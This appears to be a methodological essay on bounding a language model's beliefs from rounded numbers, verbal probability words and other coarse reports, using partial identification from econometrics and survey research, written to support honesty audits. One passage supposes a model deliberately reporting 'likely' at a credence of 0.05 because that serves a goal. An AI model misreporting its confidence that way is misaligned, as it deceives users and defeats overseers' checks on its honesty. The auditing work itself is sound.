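# Bounding an AI system's beliefs from coarse or incomplete reports

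## Beliefs, reports and the set of beliefs a report allows

Suppose a person asks a language model whether a bridge will open on schedule, and the model answers that this is "likely". A degree of belief of either 0.65 or 0.85 would have produced that word, so the person cannot tell from the word alone which it was. The word still carries some information, since a degree of belief of 0.05 would not normally lead to "likely". Partial identification, a method that econometricians developed for incomplete data, suits this situation because it finds every degree of belief that the evidence and a list of stated assumptions allow.

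Language models often express uncertainty coarsely, and sometimes they decline to answer at all. This makes it harder to judge whether a model is honest, because lying means asserting what one believes is false, and so we can't judge whether a model lied without judging what it believed. Much of the theory on bounding beliefs from such reports comes from research on human survey respondents. To apply it to a model, we need some quantity that can properly be called a belief, and a reasonably stable link between that quantity and what the model outputs. Survey researchers mostly take both for granted.

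### The identified set

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives the example of a credence of 0.25 in rain today. A *report* is anything an observer sees that should reflect a credence: a number, a word, a sampled answer, a list of probabilities or a refusal. The *reporting rule*, *R*, maps a credence to the report it produces. A rule that gives the same report for many credences is a *coarsening*. Rounding is the familiar case. *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Manski and Molinari, 2010) describes it as giving one value whenever the true number lies in an interval.

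For a single report *r*, the *identified set* contains all credences *b* that the rule would have turned into that report:

*B*(*r*) = { *b* in [0, 1] : *R*(*b*) = *r* }

If a model uses "likely" for every credence from 0.60 to 0.90 and for no other, then *B*("likely"), the set of credences the report allows, is the interval [0.60, 0.90]. Econometricians call it *point identification* when the set contains only one value. An observer learns nothing about the model's credence from a report whose set is the whole range from 0 to 1.

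The formula assumes that *R* is known, but it usually isn't. Suppose an observer thinks the model might follow either of two rules, one that uses "likely" for probabilities from 0.60 to 0.90 and one that uses it for 0.55 to 0.80. The identified set then contains every probability that either rule allows, [0.55, 0.90]. Each further rule that the observer cannot exclude either enlarges the set or leaves it unchanged.

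Bounds can be correct and still looser than they need to be. Under the first of those rules, the credence certainly lies between 0.50 and 1, but that interval includes values the rule excludes. *Sharp bounds* can be narrowed only by more data or more assumptions. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls the looser kind an outer region and grants that it is often easier to compute and sometimes good enough. For example, the interval from 0.50 to 1 is enough to show that the model thinks the bridge is at least as likely as not to open on time. But a loose bound is less likely to expose a wrong assumption. If other evidence put the credence at 0.95, it would conflict with the sharp interval but not with the loose one.

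### Why asking again does not help

Suppose the observer repeats the question ten thousand times and gets "likely" every time. This establishes beyond reasonable doubt that the model answers "likely", but not whether the probability it assigns is 0.65 or 0.85, since both would produce the same answers. This is a problem of identification, which would remain even if the observer knew the full probability distribution of the observations. Sampling error comes from not yet knowing that distribution, and a larger sample reduces it. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces the distinction to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 proposed imagining that the observer already knows the distribution and then asking what remains unknown.

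Manski's standard illustration is a survey that some people do not answer. Suppose 80 per cent respond, and 60 per cent of those say yes. Those who said yes make up 48 per cent of the population. The other 20 per cent might all have said no or all have said yes, so the true share lies between 48 and 68 per cent. These are *worst-case bounds*, which let every unobserved value take its most extreme possible value. A survey a hundred times larger with the same response rate would estimate the two endpoints more precisely, but they would still be 20 points apart.

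*Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (Dixon, 2026) states the same limit for language-model output. If two different underlying distributions lead to the same observable record, no estimator can tell them apart, however large the sample. To distinguish them, the observer needs a different kind of data, and could ask the model for a percentage or watch what it does when something depends on the bridge.

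### What a narrower answer costs

With the data fixed, only assumptions can shrink the set. But stronger assumptions make a conclusion less believable, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. In the survey, a researcher can narrow the range of 48 to 68 to the single figure 60 by assuming that the people who didn't answer resemble those who did. Social scientists routinely make this assumption, but Manski thinks it is rarely credible for observational data, as opposed to data from an ideal randomised experiment.

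For the word "likely", too, each stronger assumption narrows the range of possible credences but is easier to doubt than the one before. With no assumptions about the reporting rule, the credence could be anything from 0 to 1. If the model never uses "likely" for something it thinks less probable than not, the range becomes 0.50 to 1. If it uses the word as some group of human readers does, the range might become 0.60 to 0.90. Taking the middle of that range as the best guess gives 0.75, but nothing in the word itself supports that choice.

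Molinari describes the usual approach, which is to start from the data alone, then add assumptions and report how each one changes the set. It is also legitimate to start with assumptions strong enough for a single answer and then relax them, an option *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) mentions. Either way, the reader sees which part of the conclusion came from the data.

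The statistician William Cochran helped propose worst-case bounds for survey non-response in 1954, but by 1977 he had concluded that such bounds were often too wide to use. Manski argues that a wide set is itself a finding, because it shows that a precise figure from the same data gets its precision from an assumption. Weak assumptions also give people who disagree about strong ones something they can all accept. Manski offers less guidance on how to measure credibility. He calls it a subjective concept that may defy deep definition, and his law only compares the credibility of a set of assumptions with that of a stronger version of the same set.

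### Coarseness, noise and distortion

A report may differ from the credence behind it because of random noise as well as coarseness. Language models generate text by repeatedly assigning probabilities to possible next tokens (words or word fragments) and picking one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The same question can therefore get the answer "93%" on one run and "97%" on the next. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, conclude that a single stated confidence cannot directly reveal a credence. They find it plausible that a hundred answers clustering around 95% would indicate a credence of about 0.95, but add that nobody has yet explained what mechanism would make the answers track a credence.

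The remaining cause is distortion, a systematic shift between what the model believes and what it reports. It can arise without intent. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) note that fine-tuning may lead a model to state distorted probabilities, and they distinguish this from holding an inaccurate belief in good faith. Distortion can also be deliberate, as when a model with a credence of 0.05 answers "likely" because that answer serves a goal.

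Repetition helps with noise but not with the other two problems. Distortion does the most damage to a bound, because the true credence may lie outside the interval and this can't be detected from the report. The usual protection is to assume *good-faith reporting*, meaning that the report is a coarse version of the credence and not a deliberate distortion of it. Without some restriction like this, any credence could produce any report, and the identified set is again everything from 0 to 1.

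Assuming good faith makes honesty hard to test, though. If we include in the interval for "likely" only the credences that would lead an honest model to say "likely", we need evidence from outside the report to show that the model was dishonest.

### One unknown credence, or a credence that is itself a range

The interval from 0.65 to 0.85 can be read in two ways. The model may have a single credence, perhaps 0.71, which the observer can only narrow down to that range. Or no single number may describe the model's state of belief, and the interval itself is the belief. In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, Levi (1985) pointed to a similar equivocation in earlier work on sets of probabilities. He used "imprecision" for the observer's limited knowledge of a definite credence and "indeterminacy" for a state that has no definite value, but later philosophers mostly call indeterminate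 states "imprecise".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares an imprecise belief state to a committee. Each member holds one complete set of probabilities, and the members together represent one person's opinions. In Mahtani's example, a person's credence in a claim is the range from 0.1 to 0.4.

A perfect measurement would narrow the observer's interval to 0.71 but leave the committee's interval unchanged. The difference also matters when someone asks whether the credence exceeds 0.8. If the credence is 0.71, the answer is no, even though the observer cannot tell. If the committee members' credences range from 0.65 to 0.85, some are above 0.8 and some below, so the question has no yes-or-no answer. The formula for *B*(*r*) applies to a single credence. For a committee, the unknown would be a pair of endpoints, and the identified set would be a set of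 such pairs.

### What "the model's belief" refers to

People who write about a model's belief may have any of several quantities in mind.

**The probability that best explains a model's decisions.** In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) collected 16 outputs, some probability judgements but mostly decisions, on each of 500 cases in three settings: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and forecasting social-science experiments. They tested whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the outputs, predicts the rest. For highly capable models it does, scoring 0.8 to 0.95 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance. It works much less well for weak models, so a weak model may not have much of a belief, in this sense, to bound. Smolin and Wilder fix the scale of the number by requiring the model's stated probabilities to equal it on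 average, so if a model shaded all its stated probabilities upwards, the inferred belief would rise too.

An AI system's belief can be defined as a state readable from its activations, the numbers a neural network computes while it processes a text. Researchers train small classifiers called probes to read these activations. Chalmers distinguishes judgements that are active at a given moment, which the activations encode, from standing beliefs, which would be stored in the model's weights even when they are not active.

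**The model's distribution over outputs.** If a model gives the token "True" a probability of 0.75 after some statement, many researchers take its credence in the statement to be 0.75. Keeling and Street object that these are probabilities of pieces of text, not of claims about the world. How often each answer appears also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. Dixon distinguishes the quantities involved using the example of a medical triage system. The model gives the phrase "urgent review" a probability of 0.38 and "immediate escalation" 0.17. Both phrases mean the same thing for this purpose, so urgency gets 0.55 in total. A separately specified probability model gives urgency 0.60. A printed sentence giving the probability as 70 per cent would be a third number, and the three need not be equal. Dixon does not claim that any of them is the model's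 internal belief.

A credence belongs to a model together with the particular text in its context, unless it is explicitly defined as an average over such texts. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which stretch the model had just produced.

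### Whether there is anything to bound

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what an internal state would have to be like to count as a belief. They propose four conditions:

- *Accuracy*: on questions where one expects the model to know the answer, the state should mostly mark truths as true.
- *Coherence*: the credences should roughly obey logic and the rules of probability, and should not change when someone rephrases the sentence.
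- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading the state should work across subjects, for cities as well as for arithmetic.
- *Use*: the model should draw on the state in producing its output, so that altering the state changes the output in a fitting way.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and accuracy or coherence alone proves little. A state that tracks what most Westerners believe would look both accurate and coherent on most collections of settled facts. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that did well on plain factual sentences, but accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added negated ones. They look inside the model because in 2024 they thought its behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken that reason for the most capable models. The conditions still stand, and Herrmann and Levinstein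 accept that a model might satisfy none of them, in which case talking about its beliefs would not be much use.

Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have credences but call the evidence inconclusive. They warn that current ways of measuring credences may yield generally false results even if the credences exist. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, attribute the difficulty to inferring beliefs from behaviour. To infer an animal's beliefs from its behaviour, an observer needs to know what it wants, and food is usually a fair guess. With a language model, the observer is unsure of both the belief and the goal. The model's apparent beliefs also shift with context far more than an animal's do, and the observer may be unable to tell a changed belief from role-play. Several attributions of belief might then predict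 the same behaviour, with no "ground truth" about which is correct.

The answer to this objection is to state first which quantity is being bounded. A token probability is a definite quantity once the model, prompt and settings are fixed. The output of a given probe is also definite, as is the number that best predicts a given list of decisions under a given statistical model. Researchers can state bounds for any of these without deciding whether it is a mental state. Chalmers similarly describes "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat can have because it represents the current temperature and aims at a target temperature. Attributing these attitudes to it doesn't require assuming that it has a mind.

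This answers the charge that there is nothing definite to bound, but bounds on a token probability are not bounds on the number that explains the model's decisions unless a further assumption ties the two together. The reply also does not refute the sceptic. If several credences predict a model's behaviour equally well, all of them go into the identified set, and an econometrician would normally add that one of them is the true one. Smith and colleagues doubt that there is a single true one. The calculation is the same either way, but on their view the set describes the model's state and not the observer's ignorance, much as with the committee.

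### Four questions to ask of a credence

Suppose a model labels two statements "likely", meaning a credence of 0.60 to 0.90, and two others "unlikely", meaning a credence of 0.10 to 0.40. The conclusions we can draw from these four labels depend on the question we ask.

- *One credence.* The answer is the interval for that statement.
- *The average credence over many questions.* It lies between the average of the lower limits and the average of the upper ones, here 0.35 and 0.65. More statements of the same kind would not narrow this, because nothing stops all the credences from sitting at the same end of their intervals.
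- *The share of statements the model believes.* This needs a cut-off above which a credence counts as belief. With the cut-off at 0.5 the share is exactly one half, so four vague words give point identification.
- *Whether a credence passes a threshold.* The answer is yes if the whole interval lies above the threshold and no if the whole interval lies below it. Against a threshold of 0.7 both "unlikely" statements fail. For each "likely" one the interval contains credences on both sides, and if the honesty of a statement depends on that threshold, an auditor has to return the verdict *unresolved*.

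## Rounded and binned numbers

A model's stated confidence usually looks more exact than it is. A reply of "95%" might come from a credence of exactly 0.95, from any credence between 0.925 and 0.975, or from a habit of printing 95 whatever the credence. Econometricians handle rounding by replacing each number with an interval and working with the intervals. A 95 printed out of habit is harder to handle and can widen the final bounds far more than rounding does.

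Sometimes the observer knows the interval from the start. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, asks people who won't give their exact income whether it is above or below a series of thresholds, which places it in a bracket. An auditor could do the same with a model by asking whether a statement's probability is above 50 per cent, then whether it is above 75. Econometricians call the result *interval data*. For each income or probability, the observer has a lower and an upper bound and assumes that the true value lies between them.

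### Bounds on averages and shares

Suppose a model's answers place four of ten credences between 0 and 50 per cent, three between 50 and 75, and three between 75 and 100. As with the labels "likely" and "unlikely", the average credence lies between the average of the lower ends, here 37.5 per cent, and the average of the upper ends, here 72.5. If *L* and *U* are the two ends for a question and *b* is the credence,

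mean of *L* ≤ mean of *b* ≤ mean of *U*

These bounds are sharp, because moving all the credences together from the bottoms of their brackets to the tops produces every average in between.

The share of credences at or below a threshold *t* needs a count instead of an average. The lower bound counts the intervals that lie wholly at or below *t*, and the upper bound counts all that start there:

share with *U* ≤ *t* ≤ share with *b* ≤ *t* ≤ share with *L* ≤ *t*

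With a threshold of 60 per cent, four of the ten credences certainly fall below it and the three in the middle bracket might, so the share below it is between 40 and 70 per cent. All the uncertainty comes from brackets that straddle the threshold. An auditor who cares about one threshold should therefore put a bracket edge there.

Molinari warns that these bounds are sharp for one threshold at a time but not for the whole distribution of credences. Suppose half the intervals run from 40 to 60 and the other half from 0 to 100. A distribution with half the credences at 20 and half at 80 satisfies the inequality at every threshold, yet it puts nothing between 40 and 60, where at least half the credences must be. To exclude such cases, Molinari requires that, for every range of values, the share of credences in the range be at least the share of intervals that lie wholly inside it. This matters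 when estimating how often a model's credence is near 50, because that question involves two thresholds.

### Inferring how a person rounds

An observer who receives a rounded number has to infer the interval that contains the unrounded one. A single answer of 30 per cent doesn't show how wide that interval is, since people who round to the nearest 1, 5 or 10 can all give it. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, Manski and Molinari infer how a person rounds from that person's other answers in the Health and Retirement Study, which asks for the percentage chance of events such as living to 75, leaving an inheritance or seeing share prices rise. If all of a person's answers are multiples of 10, and at least one is not 0, 50 or 100, their method treats that person as rounding to the nearest 10.

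The 2006 survey they used had 38 such questions and about 17,000 respondents. The most precise answers from 51 per cent of respondents were multiples of 5, such as 35, and those from another 26 per cent were multiples of 10. About 4 per cent used only 0, 50 and 100. Another 12 per cent gave at least one very low or very high number, such as 2 or 97, and only 4 per cent gave an unrounded number between 6 and 94.

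Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, extended this to seven waves of the survey, from 2002 to 2014, with an average of 107 answers per person. Rounding habits were fairly stable, with about 80 per cent of people staying in the same rounding category or moving to a neighbouring one from one wave to the next. About half of the respondents round more finely near 0 and 100 than in the middle, while about 5 per cent do the opposite. Those who round more finely near the ends apparently think the difference between 2 and 5 per cent is worth reporting, but not the difference between 52 and 55.

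Their procedure takes this into account:

1. Divide the scale into a centre, from 25 to 75, and two tails.
2. For each subject area, and separately for the centre and the tails, find the finest rounding that at least two of the person's answers support. One of the two may come from another subject area.
3. Replace each answer with an interval of that width, centred on the answer, with special rules near 25 and 75.

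If someone answers 5, 30, 60 and 85 to four questions about personal finances, the 5 and 85 indicate rounding to the nearest 5 in the tails, and the 30 and 60 indicate rounding to the nearest 10 in the centre. The four intervals are then 2.5 to 7.5, 25 to 35, 55 to 65 and 82.5 to 87.5. The 2010 method would have applied the finer rounding to all four answers, turning 30 into 27.5 to 32.5.

Giustinelli and colleagues ask for two answers because overestimating how coarsely a person rounds is safer than underestimating it. An overestimate makes the interval too wide, but the interval still contains the belief, whereas an underestimate may leave the belief outside. They assume that the belief is in the interval but nothing about where. They also assume that the person has an exact belief, although the method still works for someone whose belief is a range, provided the interval covers the whole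 range.

Ignoring rounding can hide real differences in belief or exaggerate trivial ones. Suppose two people round their chance of living to 75 to the nearest 25 per cent. If one believes 40 per cent and the other 60, both answer 50, and a difference in how much they work will look unrelated to their expectations. If they believe 37 and 38 per cent, they answer 25 and 50, and their beliefs look far apart. Rounding distorts comparisons between a model's stated numbers and its actions in the same way.

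### How models use the scale

Applying this method to language models means treating a model with a fixed prompt as the respondent, and assuming that it rounds in much the same way from one question to the next. Getting enough answers is easy because a model will answer thousands of questions, but those answers look rather different from human ones.

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions, 1,319 mathematics problems and 817 questions built around common misconceptions. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two versions of LLaMA-4 and two of Qwen3. After each answer, the model stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78.2 and 92.1 per cent of its reports. The models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available values. GPT-5.2 reported 95 on 42 per cent of questions,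 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68 per cent.

The survey method would go wrong on these data. Between 88.7 and 96.5 per cent of the models' reports were multiples of 5, so even the model that used them most often gave about a hundred other answers over the 3,136 questions. The survey procedure classes anyone who gives two such answers as rounding to the nearest 1, and it would then turn every 95 into the interval from 94.5 to 95.5. Two such answers are decent evidence of a person's habits in a set of a hundred, but not in a set of three thousand. An auditor would have to set the requirement as a share of answers instead of a count, or allow for a model that rounds finely on some questions and coarsely on others.

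One way around the problem is to offer a coarser scale. Dai and Wang tested scales from 0–5 up to 0–100 on seven models, one of them added for this comparison, and 0–20 worked best for all seven. They scored each scale by how well a model's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, as a fraction of the information available to it. Moving from 0–100 to 0–20 raised the score from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for the larger LLaMA-4. In the two models they checked, the gain was the same when they made the output more random.

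A 0–20 scale is also useful for bounding because its coarseness is known. If the model chooses the nearest available value, a report of 19 means a credence between 92.5 and 97.5 per cent. But it is doubtful that models choose this way. On the 0–20 scale, the two models examined still gave multiples of 5 between 67 and 70 per cent of the probability assigned to their five most likely answers, although only 5 of the 21 values are multiples of 5. Some of this may be real confidence, since 20 means certainty on this scale. But if a model avoids 18 and 19 because it prefers 15 and 20, the interval for a 20 must be wider than the scale suggests. The score also measures how well reported confidence tracks correctness, not how well it tracks the model's own credence.

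### A rounded credence or a default?

Reading a reported 95 as an interval of 92.5 to 97.5 makes sense only if the model had a credence and rounded it. If the model prints 95 almost every time someone asks for a confidence score, its credence could be anything from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang favour this second explanation. They suggest that the models produce certain round numbers because those numbers were common in the training text, rather than because they assessed the answer.

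Part of their case is that Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on only 79 per cent of the questions where it reported 100 per cent confidence, and GPT-5.2 on 85 per cent of those where it reported 95. This shows overconfidence, but an overconfident model can still report its credences accurately. If GPT-5.2's credence really was 0.95 on those questions, its reports were accurate even though that credence was too high.

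Gemini was right on 78 per cent of questions overall, and its answers marked "100" were barely more accurate, so a reader who sees a "100" learns almost nothing about whether the answer is correct. This conflicts with another of Dai and Wang's figures, a probability of 0.79 that a right answer from Gemini carries higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half. If 68 per cent of its answers carry 100 and those are barely more accurate than average, ties are so common that this probability can't exceed roughly 0.6, however informative the lower numbers are. Calculating the ceiling separately for each of the three sets of questions gives much the same result. The two figures therefore cannot both describe the same answers, and they support opposite conclusions about whether "100" is a default.

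Dai and Wang also changed the scale. When told to answer between 0 and 73, the models still chose multiples of 5 for 71 to 83 per cent of their reports. A person who rounds to the nearest 5 would do the same, so this result doesn't settle whether the reports reflect a credence. The models' token probabilities were concentrated on multiples of 5, but that doesn't settle it either, because every number a model prints comes from its token probabilities, including one that reflects a credence.

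The strongest evidence for a default comes from the unusual scale of 3 to 38. Between 9 and 21 per cent of the reports were clearly outside the permitted range, so they were not produced by rounding to the nearest value on the scale. Most reports stayed in range, however, which means this shows only that some reports did not follow the scale.

A more direct test would ask the same question on different scales. On a scale from 0 to 200, a model with a credence of 0.95 should answer about 190, whereas a model that habitually prints 95 would still answer 95. If the answers do change with the scale, combining them can narrow the bound. Suppose a model answers 95 on a 0–100 scale and 90 on a 0–97 scale, rounding to the nearest 5 both times. The first answer implies a credence between 92.5 and 97.5 per cent and the second between 90.2 and 95.4, so the credence must lie between 92.5 and 95.4 per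 cent. This combined bound assumes that the credence stays the same when the prompt changes. The test also wouldn't detect a more flexible habit, such as always choosing a number slightly below the maximum.

An auditor could check for that habit by asking about chances that the prompt itself fixes, such as the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn with 80 red balls out of 100. If the model understands the question and answers 95, it is using that number for credences far below 0.95. If it answers 80, it can report a chance it is given, but the auditor would still have to assume that it follows the same reporting rule for its own knowledge.

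A model might also print 95 by default and go lower only when something about the question suggests trouble. In that case 95 is a coarse report, much like a probability word, with an interval of perhaps 70 to 100.

### One set of reports under six assumptions

Suppose half of a model's reports are 95, 30 per cent are 90 and 20 per cent are 70. The table shows the average credence, and the share of credences at or below 80, under increasingly cautious readings of these reports.

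| How to read the reports | Average credence (%) | Share at or below 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Every number is exact | 88.5 | 20% |
| Every number is rounded to the nearest 5 | 86 to 91 | 20% |
| 95 and 90 are rounded to the nearest 5, and 70 to the nearest 10 | 85.5 to 91.5 | 20% |
| 95 is rounded to the nearest 5, and 90 and 70 to the nearest 10 | 84.75 to 92.25 | 20% |
| 95 stands for anything from 70 to 100, and 90 and 70 are rounded to the nearest 10 | 73.5 to 93.5 | 20% to 70% |
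| 95 is uninformative, and 90 and 70 are rounded to the nearest 10 | 38.5 to 93.5 | 20% to 70% |

In the fourth row, for example, the intervals are 92.5 to 97.5, 85 to 95, and 65 to 75. The lower bound is 0.5 × 92.5 + 0.3 × 85 + 0.2 × 65 = 84.75, and the upper bound, calculated the same way, is 92.25. The procedure of Giustinelli and colleagues would produce the third row, because 95 and 90 both lie in the upper tail and the 95s show rounding to the nearest 5 there. The fourth row requires a model that rounds some high credences to the nearest 5 and others to the nearest 10. This assumption is more cautious, and it doesn't seem far-fetched for a model that gives mostly round numbers and the occasional 97.

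In this example, disagreements about rounding move the bounds by only a point or two and don't change the share at or below 80. Treating 95 as uninformative widens the range for the average much more, from 7.5 points to 55. Nearly all of that change is at the lower end, since a report of 95 has little room above it. The average credence clearly exceeds 80 per cent in the first four rows, but could be above or below it in the last two. An auditor with limited time should therefore spend it on finding out what produces the 95s.

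### Allowing for a limited number of questions

The table treats the percentages of 95s, 90s and 70s as known, but in practice they come from a finite sample of questions, so the ends of each range are estimates. If an auditor draws 100 questions at random from a large pool, the average report has a standard error of 0.95 points. If every number is rounded to the nearest 5, the ends of the range are the average report minus 2.5 and plus 2.5, so both have that same standard error.

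A 95 per cent confidence interval can be designed to contain the whole identified set, from the true lower bound to the true upper bound, in 95 per cent of samples. It can instead be designed to contain the true average credence, a single point somewhere in that set, in 95 per cent of samples. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, introduced the second kind and showed that it can be narrower.

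To cover the whole set, the auditor extends both ends by the usual 1.96 standard errors, which gives 84.1 to 92.9, but 1.64 standard errors are enough to cover the true average, which gives 84.4 to 92.6. The smaller margin is enough because the true average can't be close to both ends of a wide set. If it is near 91, the interval can miss it only if the upper end is too low. The whole 5 per cent risk can therefore go on one side, and the auditor applies the same one-sided margin to both ends because they don't know which side that is. Stoye (2007) notes in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* that a 90 per cent interval for the set is a 95 per cent interval for the true value.

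This shortcut fails when the set is very narrow. If the lower and upper bounds nearly coincide, the interval can miss the true value on either side, and a multiplier of 1.64 covers it only about 90 per cent of the time. It would also have the odd result that an auditor who knew the exact credences would report a wider interval than one who knew them almost exactly. Imbens and Manski correct this by letting the multiplier *C* depend on the estimated width of the set:

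Φ(*C* + width / standard error) − Φ(−*C*) = 0.95

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and the formula uses the larger standard error if the two ends have different ones. *C* is 1.96 when the width is zero. It falls to about 1.68 when the width is one standard error, and is practically 1.64 in the example, where the width is more than five standard errors.

Stoye found that the proof behind the general version of this correction implicitly assumes that the estimate of the width becomes exceptionally precise as the width approaches zero. That assumption holds for averages with missing data, and the issue doesn't arise when the width is fixed in advance, as it is with rounding to the nearest 5. It can matter when the two bounds come from separate pieces of evidence and nearly meet. Stoye gives a different interval for that case.

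Imbens and Manski say the choice between the two kinds of interval depends on the application. For a model, it depends partly on whether there is a single true average credence to cover. Anyone who doubts that will want the interval for the whole set. In this example, the choice moves each end by 0.3 points, far less than the assumption about the 95s does, and no confidence interval allows for a wrong assumption about rounding.

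### Getting finer reports

Instead of arguing over what a 95 means, an auditor can try to get something more detailed out of the model. One method uses the probabilities behind the printed digits. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values on a set of film-review sentences, and that more than half of its reports were exactly 95. They replaced each printed number with an average over the digits the model could have printed:

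10 × (average tens digit) + (average units digit)

Suppose a model prints 95. For the tens digit, it gave 9 a probability of 0.8 and 8 a probability of 0.2. For the units digit, after printing the 9, it gave 5 a probability of 0.9 and 0 a probability of 0.1. The average tens digit is 8.8 and the average units digit is 4.5, so the refined report is 10 × 8.8 + 4.5 = 92.5.

The formula is approximate because it uses the units probabilities that followed the 9 in place of those that would have followed an 8, which the observer can't see. The average units digit after an 8 must lie between 0 and 9, so the exact average is between 91.6 and 93.4. The method also needs a model that handles each digit as a separate token and an interface that reveals token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't. The formula only reaches 99, so it needs changing for a model that often answers 100.

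Across four classification tasks, the averaging raised the number of distinct values from 8–12 to 630–2,227. On the film reviews, a user who wanted at least 98 per cent accuracy had to discard 39.7 per cent of the model's classifications when using the printed numbers, but only 28.1 per cent when using the averaged ones. So the digit probabilities carry some information about correctness that the printed number loses.

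Averaging over a model's digit probabilities may not narrow the bound on its credence. Merdjanovska and colleagues assume that the printed number and the average measure the same underlying belief. The average would narrow the bound if a model with a credence of 0.96 put slightly more probability on the higher digits than one with a credence of 0.93. If both credences lead to the same digit probabilities, the average has more decimal places but the identified set is as wide as before. If 95 is a default answer, averaging it with the nearby numbers mostly produces a default that looks more precise.

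The other approach is to ask for a range. Giustinelli and colleagues recommend letting people answer with either a single percentage or a range, because some people round to show that they don't have an exact figure. Manski and Molinari had proposed follow-up questions about how much people round and why. Models sometimes give ranges without being asked. In Dai and Wang's pilot tests, about 8 per cent of answers were ranges such as "85–90" or fractional numbers, until the instructions ruled them out.

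In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) ask models for ranges directly. For each possible answer to a question, the model gives the smallest probability it considers plausible and the largest it considers defensible. The lower probabilities of competing answers must not add up to more than 1, and the question is repeated until they meet this condition. Yang and colleagues report that when a model sees more worked examples of a task, its errors fall but its ordinary stated confidence hardly changes, while a score computed from the ranges follows the errors more closely. This is some reason to think the ranges respond to what the model knows, which a default number would not do.

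They treat the range as the model's belief, as a committee's spread of opinion can be its belief. To use the range as a bound on a single hidden credence, an auditor has to assume that the credence lies inside it, which the wording of the prompt doesn't guarantee. The ends may also be rounded. If a model gives 60 to 80 per cent after rounding both ends to the nearest 10, a credence between the unrounded ends could be anywhere from 55 to 85. Asking again until the lower probabilities add up correctly throws away the answers that would have shown the model's probabilities to be inconsistent, so an auditor should keep the first attempt.

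## Probability words

To bound a model's credence from a word such as "probably", an observer needs the model's *production rule*, which is the reporting rule *R* applied to words. Most research on probability words instead measures an *interpretation rule*, which maps words to numbers, by asking people what percentage a word stands for. Someone who answers 75 for "probably" might also use the word at 60 per cent, or might prefer "likely" at 75.

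### Why choosing a word differs from interpreting it

Speakers can use a probability word for a narrower range of probabilities than its meaning allows, because other words would tell the listener more. For example, many linguists hold that "possible" is true of anything with a probability above zero, but a speaker who thinks something 99 per cent probable will usually say "almost certain".

Van Tiel, Sauerland and Franke (2022) tested this idea in *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability*. They showed 255 people pictures of vases holding 100 red and black marbles and had them describe, without numbers, the chance of drawing a red one. A simulated speaker matched these descriptions poorly when it used any word whose threshold the probability passed, and much better when it also favoured words that would lead a listener to the right probability.

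The range of credences that a probability word allows depends on whether the speaker would switch to a stronger word at higher credences. In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fitted thresholds to people's judgements about what a character in a maze game believed. They put "likely" at 0.70 and above, and "must" at 0.95 and above. Taken alone, the threshold for "likely" allows any credence from 0.70 to 1. If the speaker always switches to "must" at 0.95, the range is 0.70 to 0.95. The range also depends on the available vocabulary, because a model restricted to three words will use each of them for a wider range of credences than a model that can choose freely.

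Speakers may also use a word in ways that their own definition of it would leave out. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a test in which batteries last between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. People pick 2.5 hours as a "likely" duration, even though far fewer than half of the batteries may last that long. A model that used the word this way could call the front-runner among five candidates "likely" at a credence of 0.3, and an interval for "likely" that starts at 0.5 would exclude that credence.

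Some evidence suggests that the gap is small in people. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, studied 18 expressions in both directions, from words to numbers and from numbers to words, and the results agreed closely. However, in the number-to-word task, participants judged which expressions were appropriate for a given percentage. Several may be appropriate for 80 per cent, so the task doesn't show which one a speaker would pick, as a production rule must.

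### What people mean by the words

Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, collected the average meanings of 52 expressions from 20 studies of students, doctors, science writers and others. For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly between studies. They also found that adding "very" roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70 per cent, "very likely" means about 85.

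The exception was "possible", which different people understood in distinctly different ways. According to van Tiel and colleagues, its median in Mosteller and Youtz's data was 38.5 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ran from about 17 to 60 per cent. That range would be a poor bound on a credence because it leaves out half of the answers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review that draws on studies of both interpretation and production, gives a range of 17 to 89 per cent. Even a stable average gives little information about how much individual uses of a word differ from it.

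### How 19 models translate the words

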